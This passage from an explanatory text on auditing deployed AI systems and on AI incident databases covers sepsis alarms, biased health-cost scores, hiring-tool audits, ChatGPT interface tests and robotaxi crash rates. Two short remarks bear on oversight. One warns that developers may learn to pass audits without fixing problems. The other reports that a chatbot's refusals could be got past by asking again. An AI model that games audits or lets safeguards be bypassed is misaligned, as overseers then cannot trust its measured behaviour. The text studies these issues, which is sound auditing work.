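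Agweyu and colleagues accept the point and describe their result as a "temporal benchmark", a record of one model at one time. But a trial tests more than the model. Penda's clinicians ignored sound advice because it came too late or because nobody had persuaded them to read it, and a more knowledgeable model would not fix either problem. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, judging that quick feedback mattered more than the better answers a slower reasoning model could give on hard cases. Similarly, a new version of a tutor won't help pupils who never open it. Findings about how people use a product are likely to stay accurate for longer than an error rate, though they can also go out of date if a new design changes that use.

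Researchers can also work faster. The Sierra Leone trial ended on 5 December 2025, and Google published its report in May 2026. Classes used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, as they would have done outside a trial. The result therefore describes a service that keeps improving, which is what a school would get. However, nobody can tell how much each model contributed, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the learning lasts.

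The hospital could go further and make random assignment routine. Each time the supplier releases a major update, the hospital could give it to a random half of new patients for a month while the others keep the old version. Every patient would have a chatbot, so few would have a reason to refuse. These comparisons would show whether each update helped, but not whether a chatbot is better than none. The hospital would need a group without a chatbot to test that, and METR's experience suggests forming it early, before people depend on the tool and refuse to work without it.

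## Audits of deployed systems

Auditors can still examine a system once it is too widely used for a randomised trial to be practical. An audit assesses the system against a stated standard or question, and the auditor reports to someone who doesn't operate it, such as a hospital's board, a regulator or the public.

### Auditors, access and questions

A hospital's own safety team could audit its chatbot for post-surgery patients and report to the board. The team knows the wards but may not want to embarrass colleagues. A hired auditor is more detached, but has only the access the contract allows. University researchers and journalists choose their own questions, but usually have no more access to the product than the public does.

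*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by their level of access to a system. White-box auditors can examine the model's inner workings and training data. Grey-box auditors have partial access, such as technical documents and controlled tests. Black-box auditors see only the system's inputs and outputs. The table applies this scheme to the chatbot.

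| Auditor | Usual access | Something they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own team | White-box | Whether the training data included advice for patients who read English poorly |
| Hired auditor | Grey-box | Whether the supplier's safety tests were sound |
| Regulator | Grey-box or white-box | Whether the logs match what the supplier reported |
| Researchers and journalists | Black-box | Whether the advice changes with the patient's name |
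| Users | Black-box | Whether the advice was wrong in their own case |

The scheme leaves out records of what happened to people afterwards, which can matter more than the code. The hospital can't inspect its model, which it bought from another company, but it knows which patients came back with infections.

Most audits check whether a system works in a particular place, treats groups of people alike, or complies with a rule. A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a chatbot could comply with every rule and treat all groups alike but still give poor advice.

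### Auditing a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and needs quick treatment. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

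Their sample was 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. To test the model, they needed to know who really had sepsis. They used federal surveillance criteria, along with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. They then compared these cases with the model's scores, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. The published figures give these totals:

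| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and still raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model classified 80% of stays correctly, but because sepsis is uncommon, a model that never raised an alert would have been right for 93% of them.

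An alert is most useful when doctors have not already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one for every 38 alerts. The study did not test whether doctors would have treated these patients sooner in response to the alerts.

### The gap from Epic's figures

The researchers also found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

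Much of the gap between Epic's accuracy claims and the University of Michigan's findings comes from what each counted as a successful prediction. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a doctor had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but thought its definition was of little use to hospitals.

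A later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. The model had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model's AUC is not always 0.63.

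Epic disputed the 2021 study but was already working on a replacement for its sepsis algorithm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that this work began in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted it. Epic released the new version in 2022 and adopted an international clinical definition of sepsis.

### The second version at four health systems

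Wong and a different team tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The new version had a higher AUC than the old one at every site, with ranges of 0.82 to 0.92 and 0.65 to 0.84 respectively. To compare sites, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

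| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for these patients, so the researchers excluded them. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is only about 42% of all cases. A hospital also can't rely on another hospital's alert threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

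False alarms are still common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but would not make the alerts more accurate.

The model was live during the study, which may have made it look better. The researchers' definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and taken samples, and an alert could prompt a doctor to do both. Sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small, although the old version had already been sending alerts. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

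### Health costs in place of health needs

The sepsis model had roughly the right target but predicted it poorly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a system whose predictions were accurate but whose target was wrong. American health systems used it to choose patients with complex illnesses for a programme of extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

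The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme.

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, which suggests that the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses could miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.

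The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so a check of the cost predictions' accuracy alone would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care.

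The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. When the model predicted cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black patients using their actual health, which is not known when a model makes its predictions. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing what the model predicts.

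Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The researchers sent their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing data, so it does not show how many more Black patients later received help.

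### New York City's hiring law

Unlike Obermeyer's team, which chose its own question, compliance auditors must answer one set by law. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers certain software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law requiring employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

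The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 28% of the women who apply and 40% of the men:

impact ratio = 28% / 40% = 0.70

American regulators have long used 0.80 as a rough threshold for possible discrimination. To meet it, the tool would need to select at least 32% of the women. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met this part of the law.

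The ratio does not show whether the tool selects people who can do the job. Software that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.00. The ratio does not show what share of candidates the tool selects either, since selection rates of 2.8% and 4% also give 0.70.

A ratio also doesn't show how much of the gap is due to chance. At the rates above, the tool would select 14 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the tool treated both groups alike. With the same rates and 1,000 people in each group, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

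Combining data from several employers can completely hide discrimination. For example, two employers might have the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. If one employer's tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, and the other's does the reverse, each has an impact ratio of 0.50. Their combined data would show a 30% selection rate for both men and women, and a ratio of 1.00.

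The audits cover only race or ethnicity and sex. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company's settlement of a federal claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A comparison of men with women could easily have missed such a pattern, because it affected older candidates of both sexes.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Even a narrow audit could be useful if employers published it, but few did. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

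The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software is covered. An employer can argue, for example, that a recruiter makes the real decision and the tool only helps. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer with no tool from one that is hiding its tool.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary, reports that the department checked 32 companies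 and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies.

The department had also received only two complaints. The city correctly routed three of the 12 test calls that the Comptroller's staff made, so some complaints may never have reached the department. Many candidates also had no reason to complain. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduces, applicants often do not know that an AI tool is screening them. A regulator that relies on complaints is therefore least likely to hear about employers that do not disclose their use of these tools.

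Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More inspections would reveal more missing audits, but the audits would still measure only what the law requires.

### Annual audits of AI developers in Illinois

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any US state.

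Enforcement should be easier than in New York City, because there are few large frontier developers and a missing audit would be obvious. Audit quality is harder to predict. If auditors mainly check whether a company followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy could pass easily. Developers also release new models several times a year, so an annual report may describe some no longer in use.

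### ChatGPT's website and programming interface

Auditors of language models have to decide which product to test. People usually use ChatGPT through its website or app, while researchers usually send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software contact the model directly. Tests through the API are easier to automate, but they may leave out the website's standing instructions, filters and other software.

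Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested whether GPT-5.3 Instant gives the same results on the website as through the API. They used 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, for example by asking whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable with a phone when the text does not say. SafetyBench covers several kinds of safety. The researchers asked each question three times on the website and three times through the API with web search on, then did the same with it off, and collected 4,812 replies within a week.

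In the table, an answer counts as unstable if the three attempts did not all produce the same choice.

| Test | Website accuracy | API accuracy | Website unstable | API unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 79.1% | 81.9% | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 75.9% | 77.8% | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 85.9% | 88.5% | 12.3% | 6.4% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 84.4% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 12.8% |

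The differences in accuracy between the API and the website are small, and an auditor could not correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. On SafetyBench, the API was more accurate than the website when search was off but less accurate when it was on. Search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, perhaps because the questions depend more on judgement than on facts found on web pages.

Some disagreement between the website and the API is ordinary randomness. On BBQ without search, two website replies disagreed 10.0% of the time and two API replies disagreed 8.9% of the time. A website reply and an API reply disagreed 13.0% of the time, so the choice of interface added about three or four percentage points.

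The cited sources differed much more. With search on, ChatGPT's website and API had only about 4% of their cited web pages in common for a typical question. The study does not compare this with the overlap between repeated searches on the same interface, so some of the difference may be random. Still, someone who wants to know which sources ChatGPT shows the public should collect them from the website.

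Encarnación and colleagues also found that the model refused some questions on one attempt and answered them on another. They argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get past it by asking again. That worry is reasonable for dangerous requests, but the study offers little evidence for it. The model refused only six times, all on BBQ questions about stereotypes, where refusing does not protect anyone from danger.

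The audit covers one model and one week. The researchers used the website without logging in, so they did not test how ChatGPT adapts to people with accounts. They also can't say which part of the website's software caused the differences, because they had only black-box access. The hospital can avoid the problem by testing its chatbot through the same app that patients use, with the hospital's instructions and filters in place.

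### Audits that never stop

A week-long audit can't show what happens after the system's next update. Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuous audits of systems in use. The auditor would turn each requirement into something measurable, keep estimating the risk that the system is violating it, and call for action when the risk passes a limit. Developers would use the results to improve the next version.

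The hospital might require that no more than 2% of the chatbot's replies be unsafe, and have nurses review a random sample each week. But if it runs a standard statistical test every week, false alarms will build up. If the true rate is exactly 2% and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, 52 independent weekly tests have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Vadlamani and colleagues point to newer statistical methods that keep the overall chance of a false alarm low however often the hospital tests. These methods need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so they may take longer to detect a real problem.

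Agreeing on the requirement is the harder task, as Amsterdam found when it had to choose a measure of fairness for Smart Check. The same problem arose in the United States over COMPAS, a tool that courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Continuous monitoring would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were using different measures of fairness.

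Many requirements for language models are vaguer still. Vadlamani and colleagues note that much work on AI safety assumes people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it, a standard that an auditor can't monitor automatically. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a full system. They also propose feeding audit results back into development, but developers may then learn to satisfy the audit without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor could guard against this by keeping some tests secret.

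### Paying the auditor

Under Local Law 144, employers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. An auditor could produce a much better impact ratio without falsifying any figures, for instance by combining data from several employers. Langley (2026) reports in *NYC Local Law 144* that three firms produced more than half of the published audits. This may be because those firms have the most experience, or because employers return to the firm whose methods suit them best.

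Regulators could reduce this dependence by assigning auditors, requiring them to publish their methods, and repeating a sample of their work. Langley works for a company that sells such audits, so an outside check on the market for audits would also be useful.

Independent researchers also have an incentive to report failures, since a striking failure is easier to publish than a system that works as expected. Publishing the counts makes their claims easier to check. Readers cannot check a certificate that records only a pass, but they can recalculate most of the 2021 sepsis results from a few published numbers.

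### Access and cooperation

Independent auditors often have less access to the system they study. The ChatGPT researchers needed no permission, but they could not see the website's instructions or learn what users did with its answers. Obermeyer's team had the algorithm's inputs, its target and data on the patients' later health, so the team could trace the bias to a cause and test a remedy. The team could not have explained the gap from the risk scores and the patients' race alone.

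The Michigan researchers could show that the alarms were poor without seeing Epic's code, because their hospital was a customer and had both the scores and the medical records. Customers are therefore well placed to audit products that outsiders can't reach. A hospital that buys a chatbot should make sure its contract lets it keep the logs, link them to patients' records and publish what it finds.

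### Findings about old versions

Many companies object that an audit describes a version they have already replaced. This is a serious problem for a service such as ChatGPT, because its developer can change it for everyone overnight. An audit report should at least give the version and the dates, and list the changes that would require a new test.

An audit can stay relevant after a new version of a system is released, because some organisations may keep using the old one for years. In August 2025, three years after Epic released its new sepsis model, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original, so the 2021 audit still applied to their patients.

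Some faults also remain after a developer upgrades the model. If the developer of the health-cost algorithm had replaced it with a far more accurate model that was still trained to predict costs, the new model would have predicted costs better but still underestimated how ill Black patients were.

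## Incident reports and incident databases

Incident reports start from harm that somebody has already noticed, so they can reveal problems that no auditor thought to look for. An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system led to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have led to harm. Volunteers, companies and regulators collect reports of both. Their databases are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but much weaker evidence of how often they occur.

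### From event to entry

Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient with an infected wound to wait until Monday to see a doctor, and the patient arrives in the emergency department on Saturday with sepsis. The emergency doctor will see an infection, but nobody will connect it to the chatbot's advice unless the patient mentions the chatbot.

If the patient does mention it, someone has to decide whether the chatbot contributed. A nurse can read the advice in the log, but the patient may not have told the chatbot about the fever, or might have waited anyway. Then someone has to file a report. The nurse might use the hospital's internal safety system, which outsiders never see, or the patient might go to a newspaper. The event ends up in different records depending on who reports it and where, and in none if everyone is too busy or embarrassed to report it.

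Whoever receives the report has to classify it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates schemes that classify why an incident happened from those that classify the harm it caused. One editor might file the hospital's case under bad advice and another under physical injury, so a search for one term could miss an entry filed under the other. The last step is an investigation, which may not happen. The hospital and its supplier hold the logs and medical records, while the editor of a public database usually has only news articles.

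### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects published reports that people submit. Editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, they accept alleged harms and near misses, so an entry is not proof that AI was at fault. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the total at 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

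The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that groups articles into events. A small language model removes events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Another model then uses three of the articles about each event to fill in fields such as country, industry and type of harm.

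The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, more than ten times as many as the AIID. Its "hazard" category is broad and includes events that injured nobody, and one event can have more than one entry. For example, two hazards dated 12 September both cover a call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development.

### Official reports

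Regulators set their own criteria for which incidents must be reported, and they usually require the people who make or run the system to report them. The table compares the two news databases with two American reporting systems, one for medical devices and one for automated vehicles.

| Source | What triggers an entry | Who supplies it | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | A published account of harm or near harm that implicates AI | Anyone may submit; editors decide | Dates, companies, people harmed, linked articles, optional classifications |
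| OECD monitor | News that language models classify as an incident or hazard | Automated system | Summary, country, industry, type of harm, severity |
| Medical-device reports | A death, serious injury or malfunction that could cause one | Manufacturers and hospitals; patients may volunteer | Device, type of event, narrative |
| Automated-vehicle crash reports | A qualifying crash involving the automation, including many minor ones | Manufacturers and operators | Injuries, airbags, towing, vehicle movements, narrative |

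Legal duties to report make official records more complete, but the raw files still need cleaning. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) reduced 3,773 federal filings about automated driving systems to 2,668 distinct incidents on public roads. About 800 of the discarded filings were updates or reports from a second company about a crash already in the files, so counting every filing would count those crashes more than once.

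Readers of medical device reports often cannot tell whether AI was involved. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 were potentially related to the AI and that 148 contained too little information to tell. AI may therefore have played a part in anywhere from 25% to 60% of the reports. The rest could involve ordinary faults, such as a broken cable.

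Some medical cases reach the public databases years after the event. In mid-2026 the AIID added an allegation that a surgical navigation system with AI had contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation in May 2023.

### What an investigation can reveal

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A database entry based on the first news stories could record the company, the place and the death. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, also had the car's data.

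According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent the car from braking for false alarms.

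The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, but it also criticised how Uber managed safety. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked whether the remaining person was watching the road. Only replacing the driver, or only improving how the software recognised pedestrians, would have left several of these causes in place.

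Investigators need internal records to reach findings like these. OpenAI could trace the causes of the GPT-4o rollback because it had its test results and training history. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when such records stay inside a company, outsiders cannot analyse the incident or hold the company to account.

Companies can also leave things out of their own incident reports. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's report to the federal road-safety regulator did not mention the dragging, and the company later admitted it had filed a false report.

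Incident reports can omit information unintentionally. Jang used a language model to read the written accounts of crashes and compared its answers with the tick-box fields on the same forms. In at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the written account did not mention the injury. At least 237 of 512 accounts left out police involvement. The way companies described events also affected the model's judgement. The contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven. Anyone who uses a language model to sort incident reports should check its answers against fields it has not seen.

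### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports depends on how often harm happens, how much people use the system, and how many incidents they report:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Report counts can make the safer of two systems look more dangerous if people report a larger share of its incidents. Suppose people use systems A and B a million times each, and file 30 reports about A and 10 about B. If they report half of A's incidents but only a tenth of B's, A had 30 / 0.5 = 60 incidents and B had 10 / 0.1 = 100. B is then the more dangerous system, even though A has three times as many reports.

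This example was simple because it assumed equal use. For most AI products, outsiders do not know the amount of use, which is called exposure. It is harder still, even for the supplier, to learn what share of incidents people report. People may report a larger share of A's failures because A is famous, has a convenient complaints button, or makes mistakes that are easy to see.

Trends in incident counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that incident reports in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Use of AI and press interest in it also grew over those years, and we can't tell from the count how much each contributed to the rise.

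Editors' choices also affect what a database contains. The AIID added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026, an increase of 37%. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. His search preserved cases that the international press had missed, but it also made incidents look unusually common in Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

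### How well the news follows official crash reports

California offers a rare chance to check news-based counts because companies testing automated vehicles there must report their collisions and mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AIID's monthly count of automated-vehicle incidents with the state's count of collisions from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID's count never exceeded four in a month, while the state's reached 22.

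The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Late reporting could have hidden a closer match, since the average delay was 170 days, but shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20. The comparison is imperfect because the AIID's incidents apparently included some from outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising, which the state's collision count would not cover. Even so, a regulator who followed only the news would have had little idea when collisions were rising.

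Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of AIID incidents stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles fell. The fall was small enough to be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts combine incident reports with other knowledge to judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or established. Such assessments could be more useful than a false rate, but they would depend on the experts' judgement. Abraham and colleagues also describe how readily people turn informal statements into findings. An AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "a default business model", and four days later a headline in the *Guardian* attributed a similar claim to a "study".

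### Estimating the missing cases

When two databases cover the same kind of incident, researchers can sometimes use the overlap between them to estimate how many cases both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one database has 400 incidents and another has 300, with 60 in both. The second database contains 60 of the first one's 400, or 15%. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, the total must be 300 / 0.15 = 2,000. In general:

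estimated total = entries in first × entries in second / entries in both

The two databases hold 640 different incidents between them, so about 1,360 of the estimated 2,000 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the total could be from roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

The method assumes that an incident's presence in one database does not affect its chance of being in the other. Heavily publicised cases break this assumption because editors of both databases will find them, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Suppose 40 of the 60 shared entries are famous cases that both databases were certain to include. Without them, the databases have 360 and 260 entries with 20 in common, which gives an estimate of 4,680 less famous incidents. Adding the 40 back gives 4,720, more than twice the first estimate.

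Other errors push the estimate up. If one database covers mostly English-language news and the other mostly Chinese-language news, they will share few incidents even if each covers its own region well. The estimate also rises, from 2,000 to 2,400, if editors describe ten of the 60 shared incidents so differently that nobody matches them.

The AIID and the OECD monitor both rely on news, so a total estimated from their overlap would probably be too low. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would not help as a second source, because it classifies the AIID's own entries (MIT AI Risk Repository, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The hospital would do better to compare its nurses' reports with patients' complaints. Neither source would include infections that nobody linked to the chatbot, so even a good estimate would omit them.

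### Waymo's crashes per mile

Automated driving is the best-known case in which researchers have data on both incidents and exposure. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage. Its own comparison with human drivers, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines*, published in July 2026.

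| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Type of crash | Any injury | Serious enough for a police report |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its figures imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. It does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference.

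Waymo had to make several adjustments to compare its crash rate fairly with the human rate. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human rate to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo also gave more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

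Another adjustment is to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company can count only its own vehicles in crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the company's cars look much worse than they are.

For human drivers, Waymo's injury crash rate in the table is almost as high as IIHS's rate for all police-reported crashes, even though injury crashes are only some of the crashes that police record. The correction for unreported injuries explains part of this, and Waymo's greater weight on dangerous districts probably explains more.

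### The IIHS study and its critics

Waymo's staff made the first comparison, although they used published methods and released the data needed to repeat it. IIHS is funded by car insurers and does not run the cars, so its work is independent. But IIHS relied on Waymo for mileage and on companies for crash reports, and Teoh had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

Robotaxi companies report even slight contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such collisions, so Teoh's team read the accounts of 736 crashes and estimated that only 22% were serious enough for a police report, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

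This judgement affects the result but probably doesn't reverse it. Jang applied a written rule to the same kind of crashes and counted 26.8% as definitely or possibly reportable. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in proportion, its rate would still be about 61% below the human one. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes over 50 million miles. Because it had only 64, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76% given chance alone.

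Results for single cities are less certain. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure rests on about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had only two or three crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the small gap in San Francisco. If police there record few minor crashes, the human rate is too low, which makes Waymo's advantage look smaller. Waymo's own figures fit this explanation. Police are more likely to record injury crashes, and for those Waymo's advantage is larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

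Empty cars can lower the injury rate for automated vehicles, because a car with no one inside cannot injure a passenger. In Jang's data, 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. In the crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving automated vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only automated vehicles with people in them raised the 28% to 44% and narrowed the gap by about 42%.

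Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82% lower. This is strong evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of its advantage. But the injury figures may still overstate how much safer a passenger is, because they include trips with nobody on board.

How Waymo compares with human drivers also depends on which drivers are counted. Its benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would need a different benchmark. Waymo says public data do not yet allow that comparison. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, did compare its insurance claims with those of people driving newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of people's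 cars explains little of the difference.

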